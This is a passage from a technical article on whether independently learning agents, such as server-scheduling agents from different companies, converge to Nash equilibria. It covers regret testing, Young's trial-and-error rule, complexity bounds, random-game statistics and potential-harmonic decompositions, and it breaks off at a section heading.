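A working-paper version of Babichenko's article contains a stronger result for agents with finite memory. No learning rule can guarantee that the share of time they spend at pure equilibria approaches 100% across almost all games that have such equilibria. But with Young's trial-and-error rule, they can reach any fixed share below 100% in games without special coincidences among the rewards. Agents can also converge permanently to approximate equilibria, probably because an agent that experiments rarely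 enough loses so little that its behaviour still counts as an approximate best reply.

Regret testing is a rule of this kind for two agents. Foster and Young describe it with hats full of tickets, each marked with an action:

1. In most rounds of a long "day", the agent draws a ticket from its current hat, plays the action on it and puts the ticket back.
2. In a few rounds a phone call distracts it, and it picks an action completely at random.
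3. At the end of the day, it compares the average reward of each action it took during calls with its average reward from the hat.
4. If some action beat the hat by more than a tolerance $\tau$, it picks a new hat at random, and every hat has some chance. Otherwise it keeps its hat.

In matching pennies, a hat of ten tickets gives each agent 11 possible mixes of heads and tails, so there are 121 pairs of hats. The only equilibrium is the pair with five heads tickets in each hat. At every other pair, at least one agent could gain about 0.2 or more per round, so a tolerance of 0.1 separates the equilibrium from the rest. The agents find the equilibrium by chance and then stay there for a long time, because neither measures a large regret.

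Each day must be long for an agent to estimate its rewards accurately. If calls take up 5% of rounds, an agent with two actions needs about 44,000 rounds to try each action 1,100 times and estimate its average reward to within about 0.03. Occasionally an estimate is wrong enough to make an agent give up a good hat, so the guarantee holds with high probability but not with certainty. Foster and Young also left open whether the method works in every game with three or more agents, though Fabrizio Germano and Gábor Lugosi had extended it to almost all such games.

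Young's trial-and-error rule looks for pure equilibria and uses no long averages. Each agent remembers a benchmark action and a benchmark reward, and has one of four moods:

| Mood | What the agent does | What changes its mood |
|---|---|---|
| Content | plays its benchmark action, with rare experiments | if its reward rises or falls without an experiment, it becomes hopeful or watchful |
| Hopeful | plays its benchmark action again | if the reward is still higher, it raises its benchmark and becomes content |
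| Watchful | plays its benchmark action again | if the reward is still lower, it becomes discontent |
| Discontent | picks actions at random | after each try it may accept the action and its reward as new benchmarks and become content, more readily if the reward is high |

If a content agent's experiment yields a higher reward than its benchmark, the agent may adopt the new action. A hopeful or watchful agent becomes content again if its reward returns to the benchmark.

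The watchful mood prevents what went wrong with simple experimentation in the server game, when agent C took a brief 40 ms delay as its new baseline. Under Young's rule, C would become watchful, see its usual 20 ms in the next minute and become content again. It would become discontent only if its delays stayed high for two minutes in a row.

Discontent also gets agents out of cycles. When one agent picks actions at random, the rewards of others may fall until they become discontent and start searching too. Young requires that every group of agents be able to affect someone outside it because otherwise discontent might not spread to an agent that has to change its action. The rule can find (T,L) in the failing 3×3 game because a fall in rewards can make an agent search even if its action is still a best reply.

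### How long does the search take?

In a game with two actions per agent and a single pure equilibrium, agents following Hart and Mas-Colell's two-round rule have to play that equilibrium twice in a row by chance, which takes about $4^n$ rounds for $n$ agents. This is about two years for ten agents that act once a minute, and about $10^{60}$ rounds for a hundred agents.

A better rule could be faster, but Babichenko and Rubinstein (2016) proved in *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* that for some games every uncoupled rule needs a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of agents. This is true even if the agents only have to come close to equilibrium and a small fraction of them may do anything. The paper also cites an earlier exponential bound for pure equilibria by Sergiu Hart and Yishay Mansour.

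The proof divides the agents into two groups, each of which knows only its own members' rewards, and counts the bits that the groups must exchange to find an equilibrium. Babichenko and Rubinstein construct games in which this number is at least $2^{cn}$ for some constant $c > 0$. Uncoupled agents communicate only through their actions, and an agent with two actions reveals at most one bit per round. The $n$ agents therefore need at least $2^{cn}/n$ rounds.

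The theorem doesn't give a value for $c$, and the practical meaning of the bound depends on it:

| If $c$ were | Minimum for ten agents | Minimum for a hundred agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 100 rounds | about $10^{28}$ rounds |
| 1/2 | 4 rounds | about $10^{13}$ rounds |
| 1/10 | 1 round | about 10 rounds |

For ten agents, the bound is never large. They have only 1,024 joint behaviours, so if they could try these in order, one a minute, and signal whether they were satisfied, they would finish in about 17 hours. For a hundred agents, $10^{13}$ rounds at one a minute would take about 20 million years, but the theorem rules out very little if $c$ is small. It does establish that no uncoupled rule can be fast in all large games.

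Checking an equilibrium is easier than finding one, since each agent only has to report whether it could gain by changing its strategy. Finding one could still be hard even if the agents shared all their rewards. *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (Roughgarden, 2017) presents evidence that even a computer with the full reward table cannot always find a mixed equilibrium quickly in games with two agents and many actions.

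Babichenko and Rubinstein built these worst-case games so that their equilibria would be hard to find. Agents can settle much faster in games with a simple structure. If a hundred agents all start on the fast server and make better replies one at a time, they settle after 33 moves. Johnston and colleagues also give some reason for optimism about typical games. They find that better replies can lead to an equilibrium in almost every large game that has one and has no ties.

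### Is it irrational to try a worse action?

Random search requires agents to try actions they have reason to think are worse. An agent that wants to maximise its reward seems to have no motive for this, and Hart and Mas-Colell distinguish such search from natural, adaptive behaviour. But they also show that little can be achieved without it. Even a ban on playing the currently worst action would prevent convergence in Jordan's game. Each player there has only two actions, so avoiding the worst one means always playing a best reply, and play that follows best replies never settles in that game.

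Foster and Young reply that agents in regret testing need not search blindly. An agent can usually switch to the action that did best in its random experiments, and pick a mixed strategy at random only with a small probability. The proof still works if every mixed strategy keeps some minimum chance of being picked. This makes the behaviour more plausible, but it doesn't remove the exponential worst case.

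A worse action now can also lead to higher payoffs later. In the game with $t = 0$, agents in the four-cell cycle earn 1.5 per round on average, compared with 9 at the equilibrium. If only the row agent searches and the column agent always makes its best reply, they reach the equilibrium in about 15 rounds, rather than the 24 needed if both search, and the row agent quickly recovers what it lost by searching.

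However, an agent that doesn't know the game cannot know whether searching will increase its payoff. In the failing 3×3 game, two agents that always make best replies each earn 0.5 on average. If only the row agent searches at random when dissatisfied, it takes three rounds on average to find an action that earns 1, then loses that gain when the column agent makes its next best reply. The row agent therefore averages 0.25 and the column agent 0.75, and they never reach the equilibrium. A company using the row agent would have good reason to switch it back to best replies.

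## How common are weakly acyclic games?

Theorists built the games in the impossibility proofs to defeat learning rules, so they don't show how often agents will get stuck. One way to estimate this is to draw games at random. For every joint behaviour, each agent gets a reward picked independently from a continuous range, such as the numbers between 0 and 1, so two rewards are never equal. Better and best replies depend only on how each agent's rewards are ordered. The chance that a random game has a property defined by these replies, such as weak acyclicity, is therefore the share of all possible games that have it, if every ordering counts equally.

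For three agents with two actions each, as in the server game, the better-reply graph has twelve arrows, and a random draw sets the direction of each by a coin toss. Of the 4,096 possible graphs, 3,134 (77%) have a pure equilibrium, and every one of these is weakly acyclic. Suppose such a game also had a trap with several members. No member could be one change away from the equilibrium, because that change would lead out of the trap. This leaves the joint behaviour in which all three agents differ from the equilibrium, and the three in which exactly two do. Single changes link the one where all three differ to each of the other three, but do not link those three to each other, so the four cannot form the cycle that such a trap needs.

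Larger games are less likely to have a pure equilibrium. If each of $n$ agents has $k$ actions, a given joint behaviour is a best reply for all of them with probability $1/k^n$. There are $k^n$ joint behaviours, so a random game has one pure equilibrium on average, whatever its size. Some games have several and others have none. Heinrich, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games*, cite a proof by Yosef Rinott and Marco Scarsini that the share with at least one tends to

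$$1-\frac{1}{e} \approx 63\%$$

as the number of agents grows, or as at least two agents get many actions. The other 37% cannot be weakly acyclic, and agents that follow better replies in them never settle.

### Why more agents make traps rarer

A game is connected if best replies can lead from every joint behaviour that is not an equilibrium to every pure equilibrium. This property is stronger than weak acyclicity. Johnston and colleagues prove that, among games with $n$ agents and at least one pure equilibrium, the share that are not connected is at most $e^{-cn}$ for some constant $c>0$, as long as the number of actions per agent is small compared with $\sqrt{n/\log n}$. In their simulations of 10,000 random games of each size, the connected share of games with a pure equilibrium was close to 100% even with few agents and few actions.

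With more agents, a cycle is less likely to be a trap, because each extra agent may break it by switching actions. Suppose two agents with two actions each are going round a four-step cycle like the one in matching pennies. They are trapped only if no other agent can gain by switching at any of the four steps. An agent with two actions has a 1/16 chance of having nothing to gain at all four. In a game with ten such agents, the chance that this holds for all eight others is about one in four billion. A four-step cycle could occur in 11,520 places in that game, but fewer than one random game in a million contains such a trap.

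Larger traps need a separate argument. Johnston and colleagues show that in nearly all joint behaviours of a large game, many agents could gain by moving, and many arrows also lead in. They also show that best replies almost certainly lead from any joint behaviour in this large group to any other in it. From a joint behaviour outside the group, best replies soon lead into it if some agent can gain by moving. An equilibrium has arrows leading in from every direction, so there is almost certainly a path to it from the group.

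Acyclic games, by contrast, become extremely rare as the number of agents grows. Of the 3,134 three-agent games with an equilibrium, 1,862 (59%) have no cycle. If we pick two agents and fix the others' actions, the four remaining joint behaviours form a cycle with probability 1/8. With ten agents, there are 1,280 such sets of four that share no arrows, and the chance that none of them forms a cycle is $(7/8)^{1280}$. So fewer than one in $10^{74}$ of the ten-agent games with an equilibrium are acyclic. Potential games are rarer still, since all of them are acyclic.

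### When agents have many actions

*Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games* (Johnston, Savery and colleagues, 2026) studies games with a fixed number of agents and a growing number of actions per agent. As the number of actions grows, a small share of the games with an equilibrium remains unconnected. The proof works backwards from an equilibrium to find this share.

Each agent could have arrived at the equilibrium by a best reply from any of its $k-1$ other actions. These $k-1$ joint behaviours form a line. Each of them may in turn be the best reply of one of the other $n-1$ agents, with probability $1/k$ for each agent. One line therefore leads back to about $n-1$ further lines on average, much as parents have children. The probability $\eta$ that such a family tree eventually dies out is the smallest solution of

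$$\eta = e^{(n-1)(\eta-1)}.$$

With three agents, each such tree dies out with probability $\eta$, which is about 20%. An equilibrium starts three of these trees. If all three die out, which has probability $\eta^3$, or about 0.8%, best replies can reach the equilibrium only from a few nearby joint behaviours. Otherwise the trees keep growing, and best replies almost certainly lead to the equilibrium from every joint behaviour that is not itself an equilibrium.

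A game is connected if none of its equilibria is isolated in this way, but for weak acyclicity it is enough that one of them is not. The share of games that fail to be weakly acyclic is therefore smaller than the share that fail to be connected. The table gives both as percentages of games with a pure equilibrium, in the limit of many actions:

| Agents | Not connected | Not weakly acyclic under best replies |
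|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 0.002% | 0.0007% |
| 5 | 0.0000005% | 0.0000002% |

Johnston and colleagues combine this result with their earlier one to show that the unconnected share approaches zero as the number of agents grows, however many actions each agent has.

### The exception for two agents

With two agents, each line leads back to only one other line on average, and a family tree with an average of one child per parent always dies out. So every equilibrium is isolated, and the share of games that are weakly acyclic under best replies falls to zero as the number of actions grows.

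We can also see this by following the agents forwards. After the first move, at most one agent is dissatisfied at any time, and it has a single best reply, so their path is fixed. If they return to an action they have already replied to, they repeat the same moves forever. As in the birthday problem, the first repetition typically comes after about $\sqrt{k}$ moves. Each move before that has only a $1/k$ chance of reaching an equilibrium. Heinrich and colleagues calculate that the agents reach an equilibrium with probability close to $\sqrt{\pi/k}$, which is 18% for 100 actions and 1.8% for 10,000.

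The number of cycles grows slowly with $k$. *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games* (Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang, 2026) proves that the average is about half the natural logarithm of $k$, counting each equilibrium as a cycle of the shortest kind. The average number of equilibria stays at one, so most of the additional cycles are traps. The longest cycle typically has a length of order $\sqrt{k}$.

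The result is the opposite when agents use better replies instead of best replies. *When "Better" is better than "Best"* (Amiet, Collevecchio and Hamza, 2020) proves that two agents with many actions who choose at random among their better replies reach a pure equilibrium in nearly every game that has one. As the number of actions grows, the share of these games that are weakly acyclic under better replies tends to 100%.

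Better-reply traps are rarer than best-reply cycles because they must block many more moves out. In a four-cell best-reply cycle, each move only has to lead to the highest reward in its row or column. To trap agents making better replies, the same four cells must contain the two highest rewards in both rows and both columns, or an agent could gain by leaving. When each agent has ten actions, a random game contains 0.4 four-cell best-reply cycles on average, but only about one game in 16,000 contains a four-cell better-reply trap.

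Very large traps are unlikely for another reason. If the game has an equilibrium, a trap can't include any cell in the equilibrium's row or column, so wherever an agent in the trap could move into that row or column, it must prefer to stay. Each such preference is equally likely to go either way, and a large trap requires too many of them to go the same way.

When two agents have many actions, it can be a mistake to make each one choose its best response to what the other is doing now. Agents that accept any improvement, as in the second version of Arslan and Yüksel's algorithm, are much less likely to get trapped.

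The agents in the proof may switch to any action with a higher payoff, however different it is from their current one. The theorem therefore doesn't cover agents that make only small adjustments. A pricing agent that only moves its price by a cent at a time, for example, can follow far fewer arrows.

### Taking turns in a fixed order

Agents may never reach an equilibrium even if a path to one exists. Heinrich and colleagues compare agents that make best replies in random order with agents that make them in a fixed rotation. With three or more agents, random order led to an equilibrium in nearly every simulated game that had one. Under a fixed rotation, the chance of reaching an equilibrium tends to zero as the game grows. Their upper bound on this chance is below one in 10,000 for fifty agents with two actions each.

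A rotation removes the chance events that let agents leave a cycle. The current joint behaviour and whose turn it is determine everything that follows, so once the same combination recurs, the agents repeat the same sequence forever. Companies whose agents all update at set times each day could create such a rotation by accident, and they could avoid it by randomising the update times. However, among the runs that settled, those with more randomness in the order took longer to do so.

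Johnston and colleagues point out that, in a connected game, a planner who decides which agent updates next can also decide which equilibrium the agents reach through best replies, starting from any joint behaviour that is not an equilibrium.

### Do random games resemble real ones?

Johnston and colleagues' many-agent result also holds within any class of games that makes up a fixed share, however small, of all games with an equilibrium. Games with exactly five pure equilibria are one such class.

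But the games people design usually belong to classes whose share of all games vanishes. Congestion games, for example, are almost absent from the count, but they describe real traffic, and their structure makes play settle. Johnston and colleagues acknowledge that weighting every game equally makes important classes look rare, but they do it because it isn't obvious which games deserve more weight. Correlation between the agents' rewards also matters. Mimun, Quattropani and Scarsini (2022) prove in *Best-Response dynamics in two-person random games with correlated payoffs* that, for two agents with many actions, even a small fixed chance that their rewards coincide is enough for best replies to settle.

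Real games can also be harder than random ones. With independent rewards, any agent's move changes the rewards of all the others, so a third agent can easily break up a cycle between two. In a real system, many agents may hardly affect one another. Suppose two agents out of fifty play the 3×3 game with $t = 0$ and the other 48 have no influence on their rewards. Those two can be trapped in their four cells whatever the others do, so the whole game is not weakly acyclic, no matter how many unrelated agents are added.

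Excluding ties is a smaller problem, at least when agents have two actions. Rewards often tie in practice, for instance if a task can only succeed or fail. *Pure Nash equilibria and best-response dynamics in random games* (Amiet, Collevecchio and colleagues, 2019) shows that if two rewards are equal with probability $\alpha$, a large game with $n$ agents has about $(1+\alpha)^n$ pure equilibria. With twenty agents and a 50% chance of success, that is about 3,300. A higher $\alpha$ also creates more traps, but *Finding pure Nash equilibria in large random games* (Collevecchio, Nguyen and Zhong, 2024) proves that agents moving in random order still reach an equilibrium before any trap, with a probability that tends to 100% as the number of agents grows. Johnston and colleagues know of no such results for games with ties and more than two actions.

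The most serious limitation is time, because a path to equilibrium can exist from every joint behaviour and still be very hard to find by chance. Take a random game in which twenty agents have two actions each and move one at a time. An agent that has just moved is playing its best reply, and each of the other nineteen is doing so with probability 1/2, so a newly reached joint behaviour is an equilibrium with probability $1/2^{19}$. The agents therefore need roughly half a million moves, which would take about a year at one move per minute. With thirty agents, it would take about a thousand years. Johnston and colleagues likewise expect best replies with inertia to take exponentially long.

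The server game settles quickly because crowding steers the agents towards an equilibrium. A typical random game has nothing that steers the agents this way, even though it is almost certainly weakly acyclic if it has an equilibrium.

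## What happens when objectives are partly cooperative and partly competitive?

In the server game, crowding lowers every agent's payoff, whoever causes it. When agents come from different companies, their payoffs may depend more on which agents they share with. Suppose agent 1 loses 1 if it shares a server with agent 2, and loses $w$ if it shares with agent 3. Agent 2 loses 1 if it shares with agent 1. Agent 3 gains 1 if it shares with agent 1, perhaps because it can reuse files that agent 1 has loaded. Agents 2 and 3 don't affect each other.

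Agents 1 and 2 both want to be apart, so their interests agree. Agents 1 and 3 are in conflict, and $w$ measures how much agent 1 minds. The two servers are otherwise identical, so there are only four situations:

| Situation | Who gains by moving if $w < 1$ | Who gains by moving if $w > 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 share, 2 is alone | nobody | agent 1 |
| 1 and 2 share, 3 is alone | agents 1, 2 and 3 | agents 2 and 3 |
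| 2 and 3 share, 1 is alone | agent 3 | agent 3 |
| All three share | agents 1 and 2 | agents 1 and 2 |

If $w$ is below 1, every better-reply path ends within three moves. The longest starts with agents 1 and 2 on the same server. Agent 3 joins them, agent 1 moves to the empty server, and agent 3 follows. Agent 1 would still prefer to avoid agent 3, but its only alternative is to join agent 2, which is worse.

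If $w$ is above 1, agent 1 does better by joining agent 2, so it moves. Agent 2 then leaves to get away from agent 1, and agent 3 follows agent 1. The agents are now grouped as they were at the start, but with the servers swapped. There is no pure equilibrium, so some agent always has a better reply and the moves never stop.

The game therefore changes from acyclic to not even weakly acyclic when one agent's dislike of another passes 1. Agents can settle despite some conflict, but a small change in one company's objective can prevent them from settling.

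### Competition removes equilibria

In *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2018) studied how often conflict has this effect. They drew the rewards of two-agent games at random and measured competition by the correlation between the two agents' rewards, which ranges from −1 (the game is zero-sum) to +1 (both agents always earn the same).

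They generated 1,000 games with 20 actions per agent and ran six learning rules on each from 100 starting points. The rules ranged from reinforcement learning, in which an agent repeats what paid well, to a rule under which each agent predicts the other's next move. Pangallo and colleagues predicted how often learning would fail from the best replies alone, using the ratio

$$\frac{C}{C+E},$$

where $C$ is the number of each agent's actions that lie on best-reply cycles and $E$ is the number of pure equilibria. A game with one equilibrium and one four-cell cycle, in which each agent uses two actions, has a predicted failure rate of 2/3. The prediction fitted all six rules fairly well, with a weighted $R^2$ above 0.75, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

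Best-reply cycles become more common as games become larger and more competitive. With 10 actions per agent and a correlation of −0.7, only 2.7% of games have none.

Pangallo and colleagues call these games acyclic, but they considered only best replies. In a two-agent game without ties, agents playing best replies cannot leave a best-reply cycle, so 2.7% is also the share of games that are weakly acyclic under best replies. The share that are weakly acyclic under better replies is at least as large. Agents following some of the six rules seem to escape cycles by choosing the second-best action when its payoff is almost as high as that of the best.

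With independent rewards and 30 actions, only 16% of games have no best-reply cycle, but 64% have a pure equilibrium, and better replies can probably reach one in most of those. This gap hardly matters under strong competition, because few games have a pure equilibrium. With 10 actions and a reward correlation of −0.7, a game has only about 0.05 pure equilibria on average, so at most about 5% of these games can be weakly acyclic in any sense.

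Karelas and colleagues provide a more exact comparison for several ways in which two agents' rewards can be related. Their formulas give these averages for ten actions per agent:

| Relation between the agents' rewards | Average number of pure equilibria |
|---|---|
| Identical | 5.3 |
| Symmetric (the agents are interchangeable) | 1.9 |
| Independent | 1 |
| Exactly opposed (zero-sum) | 0.0001 |

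Only about one in 9,200 zero-sum games of this size has a pure equilibrium. But in large games, longer best-reply cycles are about as common with opposed rewards as with independent ones. So the main way competition prevents agents from settling is by removing equilibria, rather than by adding cycles.

As the number of actions grows, the share of symmetric games with a pure equilibrium approaches 78%, compared with 63% for games with independent rewards, but the average number of cycles is also about 50% higher. Deploying identical agents with identical goals therefore does not guarantee that best replies will settle.

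In large random games, even a little agreement helps and even a little conflict hurts. Mimun and colleagues studied games in which both agents get the same reward at each joint behaviour with probability $p$, and independent rewards otherwise. With $k$ actions each, the average number of pure equilibria is

$$p\,\frac{k^2}{2k-1} + (1-p).$$

With 100 actions and $p = 10\%$, this is about 6. Mimun and colleagues also cite Rinott and Scarsini's result for rewards that are correlated at each joint behaviour. As games grow, the number of pure equilibria increases without limit if the correlation is positive and falls to zero if it is negative.

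However, two agents with identical objectives may not settle into stable behaviour if they always move at the same time. In *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games*, Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb (2025) studied random games in which all agents share one reward. They found that two agents with many actions who move at the same time almost always end up alternating between two joint behaviours, neither of which is an equilibrium. Mimun and colleagues calculated that if the two agents take turns instead, they reach an equilibrium after only 1.7 moves on average.

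Suppose the equilibria are $(a,b')$ and $(a',b)$, and the agents are at $(a,b)$. The row agent switches to $a'$, its best reply to $b$, and the column agent simultaneously switches to $b'$, its best reply to $a$. This takes them to $(a',b')$, which is neither equilibrium, and they then switch back to $(a,b)$. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues prove that with enough actions, the agents fall into such a loop within 16 rounds with 99% probability. A little randomness in the updates would break the loop, as inertia does for the agents in the server game. In simulations with 50 actions per agent, three or four agents usually settled without any randomness, even when their rewards were highly but not perfectly correlated.

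Correlation can also be misleading for games that people design. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from Shah and Marden, the correlation between the agents' rewards is −0.74, yet better replies always lead to the equilibrium. The correlation is negative because an agent that switches to B hurts the other. But B remains the better action for the other agent, so the agents don't cycle between actions. Whether agents settle depends on what each can gain by changing its own action, and a useful measure of conflict has to separate these gains from the harm agents do to each other.

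### Splitting a game into agreement and conflict

Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010), in *Flows and Decompositions of Games*, found a way to do this. They prove that every finite game is the sum of three parts:

- The **potential part** contains gains that come from one common function. Around any closed loop of moves, they add up to zero.
- The **harmonic part** contains gains that circulate. At every joint behaviour, the gains and losses from all possible changes by single agents add up to zero.
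- The **nonstrategic part** contains rewards that an agent receives whatever it does itself. It affects how good an equilibrium is, but not where the equilibria are.

A potential game has no harmonic part. A game with no potential part is called a harmonic game, and matching pennies is an example.

The split is easy to calculate when two agents have two actions each. Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo (2011), in *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games*, give this game, with the row agent's reward first:

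| | Column agent plays A | Column agent plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Row agent plays A | 8, 2 | 8, 8 |
| Row agent plays B | 2, 2 | 12, 10 |

In one circuit of the four cells, starting from (A,A), the agents' gains are 6, 4, −8 and 6, which add up to 8. In a potential game the total would be zero, so the entire 8 must come from the harmonic part.

At each cell, only two changes are possible: one continues around the loop and the other goes back. Their harmonic gains must cancel, so the harmonic gain must be the same at every step. It is therefore 8/4 = 2, and the rest of each gain belongs to the potential part:

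| Move | Gain | Harmonic part | Potential part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column agent switches to B | +6 | +2 | +4 |
| Row agent switches to B | +4 | +2 | +2 |
| Column agent returns to A | −8 | +2 | −10 |
| Row agent returns to A | +6 | +2 | +4 |

The harmonic part always gives the agents an incentive to keep moving around the loop, but at (B,B) the potential part gives them a much stronger incentive to stay, so better replies end there.

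The three-agent server example splits in a similar way. When agents 1 and 3 share a server, agent 1 loses $w$ and agent 3 gains 1. These payoffs are the sum of a common reward of $(1-w)/2$, which both agents receive, and an opposed reward of $(1+w)/2$, which agent 3 gains and agent 1 loses. The common reward belongs to the potential part, as does the preference of agents 1 and 2 for separate servers. The opposed reward makes a game of matching pennies between agents 1 and 3, and with $w = 1/2$ it is three times as large as their common reward. The agents still settle, because agent 1 can only get away from agent 3 by joining agent 2.

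### Why the average can settle while play goes round

If a game has only a harmonic part, agents may never settle, even when they adjust gradually. In *A Geometric Decomposition of Finite Games*, Legacci, Mertikopoulos and Pradelski (2024) studied exponential weights, a standard no-regret rule that makes the probability of each action proportional to the exponential of the total reward it would have earned so far. They prove that when agents adjust continuously under this rule in a harmonic game, play is recurrent, meaning that from almost every starting point it returns arbitrarily close to where it began, infinitely often.

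Matching pennies shows how. Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities with which the matcher and the mismatcher show heads. Under exponential weights, the product

$$p(1-p)\,q(1-q)$$

never changes. At the equilibrium, where both probabilities are 1/2, it is 0.0625. If the agents start with $p = 0.8$ and $q = 0.5$, it is 0.04 and stays there, so they can never reach the equilibrium. Instead, each probability swings between 0.2 and 0.8.

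The averages are nevertheless those of the equilibrium. The logarithm of the matcher's odds of showing heads changes at a rate equal to the difference between its rewards from heads and tails:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = 4q-2.$$

After a full loop, $p$ is back at its starting value, so $4q-2$ must have averaged zero. This means $q$ averaged 1/2, and the same argument works for $p$.

A more general version covers any no-regret rules in two-agent zero-sum games. Let $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ be the agents' average strategies and $v$ the row agent's average reward. If the row agent has no regret, no fixed strategy would have earned it more than $v$ against $\bar{y}$. If the column agent has no regret, no fixed strategy would have kept the row agent's reward below $v$ against $\bar{x}$. Neither agent can therefore gain by deviating from $(\bar{x},\bar{y})$, so the pair is an equilibrium.

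The second step requires the column agent's reward to be exactly the negative of the row agent's. When objectives are partly opposed, having no regret guarantees only a coarse correlated equilibrium, which can be a weak guarantee. Legacci and colleagues cite a result by Viossat and Zapechelnyuk that agents can have no regret even if they play only actions for which some alternative is better whatever the others do.

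Even in zero-sum games, the continuous model makes play itself look more stable than it is. When agents play in separate rounds, standard exponential weights moves away from the equilibrium in games like matching pennies. A variant that treats the latest rewards as a forecast of the next ones converges, but only if each agent sees exactly what all its actions would have earned. Oblivious agents don't see this, and without it the variant also diverges.

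Harmonic and zero-sum games overlap but are not the same. Suppose the row agent gains 1 and the column agent loses 1 whenever the row agent plays A, and the column agent's own action has no effect. This game is zero-sum, but it is also a potential game, and the row agent plays A.

### Settling by exploring more

Agents with conflicting objectives can also settle into stable behaviour if they explore enough. *Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-learning Dynamics* (Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras, 2023) analyses a smooth form of Q-learning in repeated games. Each agent plays action $b$ with probability proportional to $e^{Q_b/T}$, where $Q_b$ is the action's estimated reward and $T$ is the exploration rate. A higher $T$ makes choices more random.

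They prove that in a continuous-time model of this rule, $n$ agents converge to a single set of probabilities in any game if every agent's exploration rate satisfies

$$T > \delta\,(n-1),$$

where $\delta$ is the most that one agent's change of action can alter another's reward from any given action. In the server example with $w = 1.1$, $\delta$ is 1.1, so $T$ must exceed 2.2. At that rate, an agent picks an action that earns 1 more than the alternative only 61% of the time.

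The only stable outcome here is for all three agents to toss fair coins, which is not very useful because their jobs keep moving between servers at random. Their total reward is also slightly lower, averaging −1.05 per round, compared with −0.97 if one randomly chosen agent at a time switched to a better reply. Hussain and colleagues likewise found games in which pushing agents towards equilibrium through exploration lowered their rewards.

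The required exploration need not grow with the total number of agents if each interacts with only a few others. *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players* (Hussain, Leonte and colleagues, 2024) derives conditions that depend on the number of neighbours and on how cooperative each pair of neighbours is. If every pair plays a zero-sum game, any positive amount of exploration suffices. In the server example with $w = 1.1$, the paper's measure of cooperation is 2 for agents 1 and 2, but only 0.1 for agents 1 and 3. The more cooperative pair raises the required rate because cooperation can create several equilibria, and the theorem guarantees convergence to a single one.

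### Potentialness

Bichler, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness*, turned the split into a single score. They list an agent's gain for every possible change by one agent, and split the list into its potential and harmonic parts. Potentialness is

$$P = \frac{\lVert \text{potential part} \rVert}{\lVert \text{potential part} \rVert + \lVert \text{harmonic part} \rVert},$$

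where the size $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ of a part is the square root of the sum of its squared gains. For the two-by-two game above, the sizes are $\sqrt{4^2+2^2+10^2+4^2} \approx 11.7$ and $\sqrt{4 \times 2^2} = 4$, so $P$ is about 0.74. Matching pennies scores 0, Shapley's game 0.36 and the Prisoner's Dilemma 1.

Bichler and colleagues generated a million random games of each size and tested whether a version of exponential weights with separate rounds converged in games that had a strict pure equilibrium. It rarely converged when potentialness was below 0.4 and usually did when it was above 0.6. Because the test excluded games without a strict pure equilibrium, these thresholds indicate only whether learners find an equilibrium that exists. Games with higher potentialness were also more likely to have such an equilibrium.

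The same contrast appears in auctions, which have more structure. Suppose two bidders each value an item at 10, bid in whole numbers, and toss a coin if they tie. In a first-price auction, only the winner pays its bid. The bidders outbid each other until both bid 8 or both bid 9, and then neither can gain by changing its bid.

In an all-pay auction, the loser pays too. When one bidder bids 9 against the other's 8, the other is paying 8 for nothing, so it drops to 0. The first bidder then cuts its bid to 1, the second bids 2, and the bidding starts again. Bichler and colleagues found that all-pay auctions have very low potentialness and that learning doesn't converge in them. First-price auctions have much higher potentialness, and learning converges. But if the bidders don't know each other's valuations, the all-pay auction has a pure equilibrium, and gradient-based algorithms can learn it.

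The thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6 do not apply to every game. Bichler and colleagues also recombined the potential and harmonic parts of several auctions and contests in different proportions. Learning began to converge at a different potentialness in each case, at the point where a strict pure equilibrium appeared. This suggests that potentialness is useful largely because it helps predict whether such an equilibrium exists.

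### Do near-potential games keep the guarantee?

A game can be very close to one in which agents settle and still have no pure equilibrium. Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo illustrate this with a game in which $\theta$ is a small number:

| | Column agent plays A | Column agent plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Row agent plays A | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Row agent plays B | 1, 0 | $\theta$, 2 |

If $\theta$ is 0.01, better replies always lead to (B,B). If it is −0.01, the row agent gains 0.01 by leaving (B,B), and the agents cycle through all four cells forever. Yet potentialness is almost the same in both games, at 0.416 in the first and 0.412 in the second. Similarly, potentialness in the server example is 0.51 with $w = 0.9$, when the agents settle, and 0.49 with $w = 1.1$, when they don't.

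Candogan and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for games near a potential game. Let $\delta$ now be the largest difference between what an agent gains from a move in the actual game and in the nearby potential game, and let $h$ be the number of joint behaviours. Agents making better replies eventually stay among joint behaviours where no agent could gain more than $\delta h$ from a move.

To see why, suppose a sequence of better replies forms a cycle. Each move raises the nearby game's potential by at least the mover's gain minus $\delta$. The potential returns to its starting value, so the gains around the cycle total at most $\delta$ times the number of moves. A cycle that visits no joint behaviour twice has at most $h$ moves, so no single gain can exceed $\delta h$.

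This bound is often too loose to be useful. In the two-by-two game that ends at (B,B), $\delta$ is 2 and $h$ is 4, so the bound is 8. But no agent can gain more than 8 in that game, so the guarantee is trivial, even though better replies do settle. With twenty agents and two actions each, $h$ is over a million.

The same reasoning suggests a remedy, which is for agents to ignore any gain of $\delta$ or less. Every move they make then raises the nearby potential, so they cannot cycle, and they stop at a joint behaviour where no agent could gain more than $\delta$. Often, a much smaller tolerance is enough. With $\theta = -0.01$, agents that ignore gains below 0.02 stay at (B,B). In the server example with $w = 1.1$, agents that ignore gains below 0.2 stop with agents 1 and 3 together. These outcomes are not exact equilibria, but a company might gladly give up such small gains for stability.

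A near-potential game keeps the full guarantee if every switch of action by a single agent changes the nearby potential by more than $\delta$. Every better reply in the actual game then also raises that potential, so the actual game is acyclic.

### What each measure misses

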